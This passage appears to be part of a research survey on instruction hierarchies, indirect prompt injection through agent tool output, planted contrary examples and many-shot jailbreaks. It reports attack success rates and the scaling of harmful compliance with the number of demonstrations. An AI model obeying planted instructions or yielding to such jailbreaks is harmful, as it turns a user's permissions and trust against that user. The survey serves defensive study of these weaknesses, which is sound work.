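Developers have mainly responded by training models on an explicit ranking of messages. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges, so that a stranger's code can reach private data. Operating systems solved that problem with levels of access, and Wallace and colleagues proposed similar levels for messages, with the system message first, then the user's, then tool output. They trained models to consider whether a lower-level instruction fits or conflicts with the higher-level ones. As Willison points out in a blog post with the same title, they did not want models to reject every instruction in untrusted text, because some are harmless.

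OpenAI later added a developer level between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the resulting rule precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and Cᵢ the set of replies that the instructions at level i allow. Going down from the highest level,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Suppose the system message limits replies to fewer than 50 words, the user asks for French, and a web page contains an instruction to write 300 words. A short reply in French follows both the system message and the user's request. A 300-word reply would break the system message's limit, so the model ignores the web page's instruction.

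The rule is less helpful when a planted instruction contradicts nothing. The recruiter whose applicant hid a line in a CV had asked for a score, and a high score satisfies that request. To reject the line, the model has to infer that the recruiter wanted a judgement based on the applicant's merits.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks the company's own policies in the same way. Users and developers can override its defaults but not its root-level rules. For example, OpenAI says that a user's request to be roasted should generally take priority over the default policy against abuse.

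To train the ranking, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5-Mini simple tasks, such as using a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, so that failures would come from the conflict, not the task's difficulty. Another model wrote lower-priority messages that conflicted with these tasks and revised them based on GPT-5-Mini's replies. A program graded the replies. The training also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that GPT-5-Mini could not succeed by refusing whenever a password appeared.

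The model's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The training also made the model's replies slightly worse. They beat those of OpenAI's older o1 in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%.

Models may also learn the ranking from ordinary training data. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that models see many conversations in which the assistant obeys the system message, so they learn to give that role more weight even without special training. If so, a stranger's text has more influence on a model when software puts it in a privileged role.

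### How reliably models follow it

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, gave six models from 2024 1,200 prompts in which the system message and the user set incompatible requirements, such as at least ten sentences and fewer than five. When only one requirement was present, the models met it 75% to 91% of the time. When the two conflicted, they followed the system message on average 10% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. They also had preferences unrelated to roles. For instance, when both requirements were in the user's message, all six favoured lower case over capitals.

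The models rarely mentioned the contradiction. GPT-4o did so in 12% of its replies, and it then followed the user's requirement less than 1% of the time. Geng and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's training on the hierarchy.

These low rates do not prove that the system role had no effect. The user's requirement came later and appeared next to the task, and either could have given it an advantage. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each conflict with a version in which both instructions are in the user's message. The difference between the two versions shows how much authority the system role adds.

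Across 41 pairs of instructions, putting an instruction in the system message made Gemma 4 31B 45 percentage points more likely to follow it, gpt-oss-20b 20 points more likely, and a smaller Gemma 4 model 19 points more likely. It made almost no difference to two other models, one of which has no separate system role in its chat format. Two Llama models and Qwen2.5 7B became 15 to 29 points *less* likely to follow the instruction.

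So role labels do influence some models, including gpt-oss-20b, whose activations had barely distinguished labels from style in the gardening conversation. This counts against the strongest version of the view, which holds that text has whatever role it sounds like. But Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested only the boundary between system and user, and most attacks on agents cross the boundary between user and tool.

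Training can also produce a ranking of roles that only appears to work. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned to put system instructions above user text. When a user asked it to check grammar, it complied, even though doing so went against the system instructions. Similar tasks had appeared as system instructions in its training data, so it had apparently learned which kinds of task to obey instead of which role.

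### How an injection reaches an agent, and how often it works

An indirect prompt injection reaches the model through material that an agent collects. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. At the model's request, the software fetches the messages and adds them to the context as tool output. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction. If the model acts on the instruction by writing another tool request, the software carries out that request with the user's permissions. The agent may still produce the summary, so a user who sees only the summary may notice nothing.

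Ye and colleagues argue that a model can resist an injected command in two ways. It can recognise that the command came from tool output and treat it as information, or it can recognise the command as a familiar attack. The second gives little protection against new attacks. In their tests on models from 2025, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time against all but one model, while an unfamiliar kind succeeded 56% to 70% of the time.

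Later models do much better in developers' own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the figures for an earlier model. VentureBeat reports results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
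|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, direct | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, direct | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |

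Indirect attacks by GPT-Red, an automated attacker, succeeded about eighteen times less often against GPT-6 Astra than against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red is a strong attacker; OpenAI reports that in an earlier test against GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. But OpenAI also used this kind of attacker to train Astra, so the result is weaker evidence about attackers that use other methods. TechRepublic notes that such percentages do not measure the chance of a breach in real use.

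In the Claude figures, the attack success rate depends heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative success rate would pass 78.6% by the eighth attempt. The actual rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts, so some scenarios must have been far harder to break than others.

Assessments of the same model can also conflict. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security testing company. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* highlights that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. Both could be true, because Mythos 5 scored between two of Anthropic's earlier models in the company's safety tests for coding and computer use.

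### Whether injections work by example

These tests mostly measure planted commands, and a single command can be enough. Neither inertia nor a gradual build-up of evidence over many examples explains this well, since the model has not been doing the attacker's task and may have seen only one command. On the evidence view, the model could still treat one sentence as very strong evidence of what the user wants, which would be reasonable if the user had written it. A model that mistook the source would then give the sentence too much weight, and authority and evidence would be parts of the same explanation.

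McMillan's study of Claude Code suggests that models can resist a contrary command and still follow their original instruction less as their own output accumulates. The agent was instructed to start each function with a particular comment, but in some sessions a second file told it not to put comments inside functions. This contradiction had no detectable effect, and the statistical analysis found the results ten to twenty times more probable if it had no effect than if it had one. Yet the agent became less likely to add the comment as it wrote more functions.

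This compares commands and examples only loosely, because McMillan controlled whether the second file contained the contrary command but only observed the decline over each session. The command was also a general rule about readable code, so the agent could have treated the required comment as an exception. A proper test would present the same contrary behaviour as a command and as a series of examples, and vary the source of each.

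### When nobody disguises the source

Contrary examples can also interfere when no speaker is disguised. Rød and colleagues trained small transformers on numbers alone, with no roles, and examples of one rule still interfered with the next. Similarly, a coding agent that copies its own omissions is reading text it did write.

Defenders of the authority view can reply that assistant text has its own authority because it records what the model has already done. Ye and colleagues note that earlier assistant text sets the character of later replies. On this account, the planted "EU" answers displace the instruction because they look like the model's own decisions.

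In this case, however, the model correctly identifies the planted answers as assistant text from their "assistant" marker. It has no way to detect that an experimenter wrote them. Distinguishing roles better would not help, and could even give the planted answers more influence. Developers could instead control who can write assistant text, or train models to prioritise an instruction over their own past behaviour.

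If a model's past conduct has special authority, examples should also have more effect as assistant turns than anywhere else. Liu and colleagues found the opposite in Gemini. Bad advice had far less effect in the model's own earlier turns than as a list of demonstrations, unless the prompt asked the model to continue in the same way. The result covers only one model and one type of behaviour, but it suggests that an apparent request to continue can matter more than the assistant label.

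### Adding examples to a defensive system prompt

Developers often write safety instructions into the system prompt. Anthropic found that such instructions on claude.ai improved how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests. If the system prompt's authority were secure, a few harmless examples should not weaken it.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two such prompts in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. The role prompt described the model as a safe, harmless assistant, and the task prompt told it to provide safe responses. Both told it to refuse harmful requests. The researchers then added either three ordinary questions with answers or three examples of refusals, and measured how often five small models responded safely to jailbreak attempts. Qwen3 8B counted as two of the five, once with its reasoning mode and once without.

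Without examples, both prompts helped. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, the role prompt raised the share of safe replies from Qwen3 8B without reasoning from 75.6% to 98.8%. Wang and colleagues report that examples strengthened the role prompt by up to 4.5 points and weakened the task prompt by up to 21.2. Both of these figures come from one older model, Qwen-7B-Chat, on AdvBench. The averages over all five models are less striking:

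| Prompt and examples | Change on AdvBench | Change over four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Role prompt, ordinary answers | +0.1 points | −0.6 points |
| Role prompt, refusals | −0.9 points | −0.9 points |
| Task prompt, ordinary answers | −6.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Task prompt, refusals | −8.7 points | −4.0 points |

The benefit to the role prompt disappears in these averages, largely because examples made the reasoning version of Qwen3 8B less safe under both prompts. The harm to the task prompt is larger but uneven; for instance, ordinary answers made Qwen3 8B 4.7 points safer when it did not reason.

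Wang and colleagues think that examples reinforce a role but draw attention away from a task instruction. However, the role prompt and the task prompt both came before the examples, so any loss of attention should have affected both. They also tested only one wording of each prompt, and some other difference between the two could explain the results.

The refusals had the most puzzling effect. They demonstrated what the task prompt asked for, yet four of the five models became less safe. Simply counting the evidence would predict that the models became safer. The hierarchy does not explain this either, because the examples contained no instruction that conflicted with the prompt.

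### Keeping data apart from instructions

Some defences try to make it clearer which text the model should obey, most simply by labelling the instructions. When Geng and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet which of two requirements took priority, it followed the right one 44% of the time, up from 20%. Labelling each requirement as well raised the rate to 77%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rates were 14%, 33% and 76%. The statement of priority usually worked at least as well in the user's message as in the system message, so the models were probably responding more to a clear instruction than to the system message's higher authority.

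Other methods change the model. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) lists several, including instructional segment embeddings, which build an instruction's priority into the way the model encodes its input. Others train models to ignore instructions that appear in data.

More varied training data can also remove shortcuts. *The Illusion of Role Separation* describes adding examples to stop the model from using the type of task as a substitute for the role. Training on the original data raised the model's score on one set of hijacking attacks from 4% to 33%, and including the added examples raised it to 72%.

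*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for teaching models to treat lower-priority text as data. Each example has two instructions, each of which applies to the message containing the other. In one, the system message's instruction is to put the user's message inside tags, and the user's instruction is to swap the upper and lower case letters in the system message. The correct reply puts the user's instruction inside tags without carrying it out. Other examples reverse the roles, so a model cannot succeed by always preferring one type of task.

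They measured the effect with a ratio:

conflict resistance = performance with a conflict / performance without one

A model that succeeds on 80% of tasks without a conflict and 60% with one would score 75%. Training on 9,544 examples raised the average score by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5 9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B. The tests included instructions injected into tool output, although the training used only system and user messages. On tasks without a conflict, average performance rose by 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by 1.1 for Gemma.

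Chen and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. In a few cases they found scores above 100%, meaning a model did better with a conflict than without one, and they regard this as a sign of excessive caution. Their training teaches a model to process a lower-priority instruction without obeying it. It may do little about planted answers in the assistant's own turns, since the training data did not cover the assistant role.

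## How many contrary examples it takes to displace an instruction

If contrary examples can displace an instruction, then the number it takes, their position and their content should help to show why. In their simplest forms, the four views lead to different expectations:

| View | Number of examples | Position | Content | Type of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier task stays active | Each further example adds less | The latest examples count most | Interference is worst when a question suits both tasks | Tasks that compete for the same responses interfere most |
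| Examples are evidence | Enough examples displace any instruction | Order makes no difference | Instructions that go against training give way sooner | Long, informative examples count for more than short ones |
| The instruction goes unused | Neutral text does almost as much harm | Distance from the instruction matters most | Instructions that oppose a strong habit fail most | Rules that the question does not bring to mind fail most |
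| Models misjudge the source | One example may be enough if it looks authoritative | Role and style matter more than place | Text that sounds like a trusted speaker wins | No clear expectation |

### Thirteen models and up to fifty planted answers

The most direct evidence on how many examples it takes comes from Camassa and Shiller, whose main experiment included the USA/EU task among its thirteen tasks. Every conversation began with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The user's first message contained the instruction and a question. After 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 11, 16, 22, 31, 43 or 50 planted answers, the model had to answer a new question itself. Camassa and Shiller tested each of these twelve numbers with 35 sets of questions, so every model faced every instruction 420 times.

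Five of the instructions asked for a fixed output, such as "USA" or "The earth is round", whatever the question. The other eight set a task, such as translating each question into Russian, answering in JavaScript or writing in a casual style. The planted answers were always incompatible with the instruction, such as a French translation instead of a Russian one. On average, models obeyed the fixed-output instructions 27% of the time and the task-based ones 43% of the time.

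The table shows eight of the models. The crossover here is the first tested number of planted answers at which a model followed the instruction in at most half of the trials.

| Model | Fixed output: obeyed | Fixed output: crossover | Task-based: obeyed | Task-based: crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | none by 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
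| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

The average crossover was 7 examples for fixed outputs and 12 for tasks, but a few resistant models raise both averages. The medians are 2 and 6. The fixed-output average leaves out Llama 3.3 because it never crossed over in that setting.

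The percentages depend partly on which numbers of planted answers the experimenters chose to test. A model that always obeyed with up to eight planted answers and never with more would score 50%, because six of the twelve numbers tested are eight or lower. A model with a late crossover may also have failed often before it. GPT-5.2 crossed over at 43 planted answers but must have been failing often long before that, because it averaged only 57% on task-based instructions. If it had obeyed all of them up to 31 planted answers, it would have averaged at least 83%.

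A few of the reported figures conflict. GPT-5.2's fixed-output average is 10% in the main results but 17% in a comparison with its reasoning version, and Camassa and Shiller do not explain the difference. In one caption they call the instruction a system instruction, but they placed it in the user's message, so the results do not show how long an instruction in the system message would last.

### Number or distance

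Each added planted answer also moves the instruction further back in the conversation, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of number from the effect of distance. Distance is an unlikely cause for the least resistant models, because four of the thirteen had crossed on fixed outputs after one planted answer, when the instruction was only one exchange away. Distance could have contributed more for Llama 3.1, which crossed only at 50 planted answers.

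Camassa and Shiller also did not test the models without planted answers. Any of these models can presumably write "USA" when nothing opposes the instruction, but some may be reluctant to write "The earth is flat" even then. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a study of conflicts between pairs of instructions, avoids this problem by also testing each instruction alone. It puts the conflicting pairs in both orders where the chat format allows, which would be a useful check in studies of examples too.

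Other studies suggest that both a conversation's length and its content matter. *SEQUOR* (2026) tests whether models keep to a user's constraints over many turns. Compliance fell as turns and constraints accumulated. Resetting the constraints partway through restored compliance to its initial level, but it then fell faster than before. Distance from the constraints alone should have produced the same rate of decline, so something else that had built up in the conversation probably contributed.

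*IHDec* (2026) measured how well a model followed its system message when the user's messages agreed with or contradicted it. Contradictions and additional turns both reduced compliance, which was lowest when the user contradicted the system message twice over several turns. The contradictions were user requests, but the paper attributes much of the drop to a conversation history that reinforced the format the user wanted.

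A model's own replies seem to be a large part of the problem. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), researchers replaced earlier assistant replies with a placeholder but kept all the user's messages. The quality of new replies often stayed about the same, and keeping the old replies in full sometimes led models to rehash them instead of addressing the new request. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that agents in identical situations imitated their earlier responses more when the context was longer.

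In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately varied the number of earlier decisions an agent had made and how far back they were. They found that one earlier decision made the agent more likely to break an unstated rule later, and that further examples added little. The effect persisted when several unrelated items came in between.

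### Why varied answers displace an instruction more slowly

Eleven of the thirteen models in Camassa and Shiller's experiment obeyed task-based instructions more often than fixed-output ones. One possible reason is that a model has to read a question to translate it, but can write "USA" without reading the question. Another is that translations differ from one turn to the next, so the model has no single answer to repeat.

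Camassa and Shiller separated these possibilities with two further tasks. In the first, the model had to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", and the planted answers were all "economics". This task requires reading the question, but the answer is only one word. In the second, the model had to ignore the question and write one to three sentences about a random animal, while the planted answers were about geography, or the two topics were swapped. These answers vary but have nothing to do with the question.

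| Share of trials in which the model obeyed | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classify the question | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Write about geography | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Write about animals | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Average of the task-based instructions | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Variety in the answers had a large effect on Gemma and GPT-5.2, compared with a small effect from having to read the question. Camassa and Shiller conclude that variety is the main source of resistance, perhaps because induction heads can easily copy an answer that is always the same.

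Llama 3.3 does not fit this conclusion. The paper calls it a partial exception because it obeyed so often that there was little room for improvement. But it obeyed 99% of the time with a fixed output and only 51% when it had to write about geography, so variety seems to have made it less resistant. Llama 3.1 also did better with fixed outputs than with tasks.

The varied answers were also longer, and their length could have helped models keep following the instruction. The fixed-output results give some evidence against this. The overall average implies that models obeyed the one-word USA/EU instruction about 31% of the time. They obeyed the instructions to output one of four fixed sentences, such as "I love being helpful", between 18% and 33% of the time, so a few extra words made no consistent difference.

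Experiments by Nam and colleagues suggest that repetition can strongly affect a model's replies even when they are long. They asked models open-ended questions from real users, then planted one of each model's own replies several times in the conversation and asked again. They collected 50 new replies to each question and counted how many were different. The models had no instruction to write something new.

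| Model | No planted replies | Two identical replies | Five identical replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 | 46 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 39 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 8 |

In one example, a user asked whether people would buy a pill that promised a flat stomach in three days. Gemini's original replies all had different wording. After seeing one of them five times, it gave the same reply in 44 of 50 attempts. GPT-4.1 barely changed, so the effect of repetition depends heavily on the model.

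The narrowing also appeared on questions with a correct answer. Nam and colleagues gave seven small models graduate-level science questions with four options, and planted a randomly chosen wrong answer. If the planted answer had no influence, about a third of the models' errors would have matched it. After two planted answers, 45% to 87% of errors matched, depending on the model, and after ten, 75% to 99% did.

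### Agreement with training

Models obeyed an instruction longer when it agreed with what they had learned in training. In Camassa and Shiller's experiments, models wrote "I love being helpful" on request in 32% of trials and "I hate being helpful" in 18%. They wrote "The earth is round" in 33% and "The earth is flat" in 23%.

Claude Opus 4.6 had by far the largest difference. It obeyed 87% of the time when told to write one of the agreeable or true sentences, and 6% of the time when told to write their opposites. Its overall average implies that it obeyed the neutral USA/EU instruction about 60% of the time. Whether the sentence was agreeable or true made almost no difference for Llama 3.3 and Gemma-3 27B, because one nearly always obeyed and the other rarely did.

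The evidence view explains this easily. In the belief model of Bigelow and colleagues, the instructed behaviour would start with better odds, so displacing it would take more examples. But the design changes two things at once. When the instruction is to write something false, the planted answers are true, so the instruction may be weaker and the examples more persuasive. Opus may also have declined to write some of the false sentences even without examples.

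The pattern was less consistent when models were instructed to express a liking or dislike for being helpful in ordinary answers. Opus obeyed the two instructions almost equally often. GPT-5.2 obeyed the instruction to express liking 48 points more often than the instruction to express dislike, while Kimi K2 obeyed it 51 points less often. Four other models also obeyed the instruction to express dislike more often. Trained values therefore cannot be the only reason some instructions last longer.

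Post-training can increase the number of contrary examples it takes to displace an instruction. Camassa and Shiller tested three versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate training stages. The first version was trained only to imitate example replies. After one planted answer, it followed fixed-output instructions 43% of the time. The second version, trained further on pairs of better and worse replies, followed them 85% of the time. A final stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers did not raise the rate further. By 16 planted answers, all three versions had completely stopped following the instructions.

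After 50 planted answers, Llama 3.3 still obeyed 95% of fixed-output instructions, while Llama 3.1, another Meta model of the same size, obeyed only 49%. Camassa and Shiller suggest that both models' high scores may come from the chat format, the training data or Meta's emphasis on following system prompts, but they leave the question open.

Training can also make a model more dependent on its context. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), researchers trained small models on simple operations on binary numbers, giving some models more demonstrations per prompt than others. Models trained with more demonstrations per prompt had a larger gap between their errors with misleading context and with helpful context. This difference remained when every model received 128 demonstrations in the test, so it came from training.

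General ability was a poor predictor of resistance. For fixed outputs, resistance had no statistically significant correlation with scores on a test of graduate-level science or a test of instruction-following. For tasks, its correlation with instruction-following scores was 0.55, just short of significance, which is inconclusive with only thirteen models. Nam and colleagues similarly found that a model's accuracy on a question before they planted wrong answers was a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards.

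### Reasoning and self-prediction

Letting a model reason before it answers helped more than any other change Camassa and Shiller tested, though they tried it on only two models. Hermes-4 went from following the instruction 2% of the time to 68% on fixed outputs, and from 4% to 60% on tasks. GPT-5.2 went from 17% to 64% on fixed outputs and from 57% to 92% on tasks, and its average no longer crossed 50% in either group.

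Some failures remained, including the trials in which Hermes-4 answered in French instead of Russian and wrote "EU" after working out "USA". In another trial, the experimenters planted eight answers of "I love being helpful". Hermes-4 correctly identified the instruction to write "I hate being helpful", but concluded from the planted answers that its programming must prevent negative statements.

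In the USA/EU trial, the model reasoned correctly and then wrote the wrong answer after only eight planted answers. Camassa and Shiller do not report how often this happened.

In another test, the researchers asked each model just before the last question whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time. Always predicting the pattern would have been right 73% of the time, because models followed the instruction in only 27% of these trials. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14% of trials but followed it in 93%.

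The question also changed how often some models obeyed the instruction. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% to 33%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 41% to 14%. Camassa and Shiller suggest that the question reminds some models of the instruction, whereas predicting "EU" makes others more likely to continue with "EU".

Six models were also told that someone else had written the earlier answers. If the models had weighed the source properly, those answers should then have lost most of their influence. Obedience to the instruction rose from 14% to 54% for Gemma-3 12B and from 8% to 35% for Gemma-3 27B, but only from 7% to 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The new wording also repeated the instruction, which could account for some of the gains.

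Llama 3.3 instead fell from 100% to 52%. A 48-point fall is unlikely to be chance, because the averages cover many sets of trials, though Camassa and Shiller attribute it to noise because they ran only 15 trials for each number of planted answers. The new wording may have disrupted a model that was already following the instruction.

### When one sentence is enough

A single sentence can sometimes reverse an instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as if it were another, then asked it to complete a sentence. They used 870 ordered pairs drawn from 30 common words, and illustrated the method with "mouse" and "letter".

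Suppose the instruction is to interpret "letter" as "mouse", and the model has to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". On average over all the pairs, such an instruction raised the probability of the substitute word (here "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the normal word (here "mouse") from 18% to 2%.

Goworek and Dubossarsky then placed one more sentence between the instruction and the test. They did not tell the model that it had anything to do with the instruction. Its effect depended on how the two fitted together:

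| Instruction | Added sentence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | Almost none |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | The preferred word reverses |
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | The preferred word reverses |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | The preference weakens |

Without an instruction, the same sentences had very little effect. Repetition of a recent word cannot explain the whole pattern either, because in the last row a sentence containing "mouse" made "mouse" less likely.

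This fits the idea that the model combines the instruction with later evidence about what it means. In the third row, someone who has just used "mouse" for a mouse seems not to be calling mice "letters". But the instruction was about how to read a word, and the test measured which word the model would write. A model could read the word as instructed and still write "mouse", so a reversal is not necessarily disobedience. The study also covers only one model.

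A model may not follow an instruction even when it is the last text in the context. In *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), six models received a conversation about a personnel decision, followed by an instruction that conflicted with it. GPT followed the instruction in all 45 runs, Kimi in 26 and Claude in 4. Some of this resistance came from the models' own stance on the decision, but if models simply favoured the most recent text, all six should have complied.

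Kimi complied in 8 of 15 runs when the earlier conversation had been consistent, but in only 4 of 15 when it had wavered before reaching the same position. This is the opposite of what the evidence view predicts, because a wavering history should be weaker evidence of what the user wants and so easier to override. With so few runs, however, the difference could be due to chance.

### Which predictions hold up

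The clearest result is that contrary answers weaken an instruction more than distance alone can explain. This counts against neglect as a complete explanation, although Hermes-4's "EU" answer still looks very much like neglect. The large benefit of reasoning also fits the idea that models often fail to use an instruction they can find and understand.

The evidence view correctly predicts that instructions in line with training usually withstand more examples. Its prediction that enough examples will displace any instruction is harder to test, because Llama 3.3's resistance to 50 fixed answers could mean only that it needs more. Researchers would need to fit the belief model to a language model's results with a few examples, then check its predictions against results with many more.

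The simplest form of the evidence view does not explain the effect of variety. A French translation shows at least as clearly as "EU" that the assistant is ignoring its instruction, so on this view it should displace the instruction at least as quickly. In the view's defence, Camassa and Shiller suggest that varied, natural replies resemble those of a helpful assistant and keep the model in that role. A tendency to copy repeated text would explain the difference more directly, except in the two Llama models.

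The effect of order is almost untested in this setting. The planted answers all followed the same pattern and continued up to the final question, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether the latest ones mattered most. We also cannot tell how much the role label matters, because every planted answer appeared as an assistant reply. All thirteen models predate May 2026, and later ones may have quite different crossover points.

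## Whether safety refusals give way in the same manner

The tendency to refuse is in the model's weights, so it cannot end up far from the question the way an instruction in the prompt can. Refusing may still be an ordinary behaviour that competes with complying, and may differ from answering "USA" only in how strongly the model favours it before seeing any demonstrations. Or it may depend on a separate mechanism that recognises harmful requests, in which case demonstrations would have to disable that mechanism rather than outweigh it.

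### The first measurements

The founding study, by Anil and colleagues, used models from 2023, mainly Claude 2.0, that newer ones have long since overtaken. It covered three kinds of behaviour, and only the first involves overriding a refusal. In the first, the test questions asked for harmful help. In the second, they asked whether the model agreed with statements typical of, for example, a psychopath, and agreeing meant overriding a trained self-description. In the third, the questions were harmless, but the demonstrations showed an assistant insulting whoever asked them, and copying it meant overriding trained politeness.

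Five demonstrations had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. For requests for harmful help, the share of harmful answers rose gradually:

| Demonstrations | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

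These refusals withstood many more examples than most of the instructions in Camassa and Shiller's experiment, where the median crossover was two planted answers for fixed outputs and six for tasks. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models. On the evidence view, the gap means only that harmful compliance starts out less likely. In the belief model of Bigelow and colleagues, if α is 0.5, the crossover point grows with the square of the starting log odds against the new behaviour. Those log odds would therefore need to be only eight times as large to raise the crossover from two demonstrations to 128.

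### The power law

Counting harmful answers cannot reveal a change from one in a million to one in ten thousand. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model gave to particular harmful replies, and found that it followed a simple formula:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n demonstrations)] = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side is a score, the negative logarithm of the reply's probability, averaged over many test questions (E stands for the average). A reply with probability 1 scores 0, and less likely replies score higher.

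On the right, n is the number of demonstrations. C sets the height of the curve, since n^(−α) is 1 when there is one demonstration. The exponent α sets how fast the score falls as n grows. The score never falls below K, however many demonstrations are added, so if K is above zero, the reply never becomes certain.

When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(score) = log C − α·log n

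This is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, with intercept log C and slope −α. Anil and colleagues describe the intercept as the chance of success without any demonstrations, but the formula has no finite value at n = 0, so strictly the intercept describes the chance after one demonstration.

Suppose that C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0 for some reply. Its score is 8 after one demonstration (a probability of 0.0003) and 1 after 64 demonstrations (a probability of 0.37). The table compares this with a model whose training has doubled C and one whose training has halved α, with probabilities in brackets.

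| Demonstrations | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 (0.03%) | 16 (0.00001%) | 8 (0.03%) |
| 16 | 2 (14%) | 4 (1.8%) | 4 (1.8%) |
| 64 | 1 (37%) | 2 (14%) | 2.8 (5.9%) |
| 256 | 0.5 (61%) | 1 (37%) | 2 (14%) |
| 4,096 | 0.125 (88%) | 0.25 (78%) | 1 (37%) |

Doubling C quadruples the number of demonstrations needed to reach any given probability, so reaching 37% takes 256 instead of 64. Halving α squares the original number, from 64 to 4,096. A safety measure that lowers α therefore protects much better against long prompts than one that raises C.

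The conversion from score to probability works well for a yes or no answer. For longer replies, the scores in the study were in the hundreds because any exact wording is improbable. A falling score on a longer reply shows that the model is becoming more likely to give such a reply, but not how often it does.

### How much the shared curve proves

Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on six sets of harmless questions, covering logic, trivia and common sense. They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaks use the same mechanisms as in-context learning in general. If so, developers may find it hard to stop these jailbreaks without damaging in-context learning.

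The harmless tests used the pretrained model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0, but the jailbreak tests used post-trained models. The results therefore do not show that both curves have the same shape within a single model.

Different mechanisms can also produce the same curve, as Anil and colleagues' own toy model illustrates. Imagine an attention head that collects a value vᵢ from each demonstration and averages them:

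hₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

This average differs from its long-run value, v, by a random amount that is typically proportional to 1/√n. If the rest of the model turns hₙ into a probability through some smooth function f, then

f(hₙ) ≈ f(v) + f′(v)·(hₙ − v) + ½·f″(v)·(hₙ − v)²

The middle term averages to zero, because hₙ is as likely to be above v as below it. The last term is a square, so its average shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The probability of success therefore approaches its limit as a power law with exponent 1.

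A second process produces the same curve. Attention heads usually give some weight to the marker at the very start of the text, and that weight also shrinks roughly as 1/n as demonstrations are added. Two behaviours could therefore follow the same curve and still depend on different parts of the model.

### Topic, size and format

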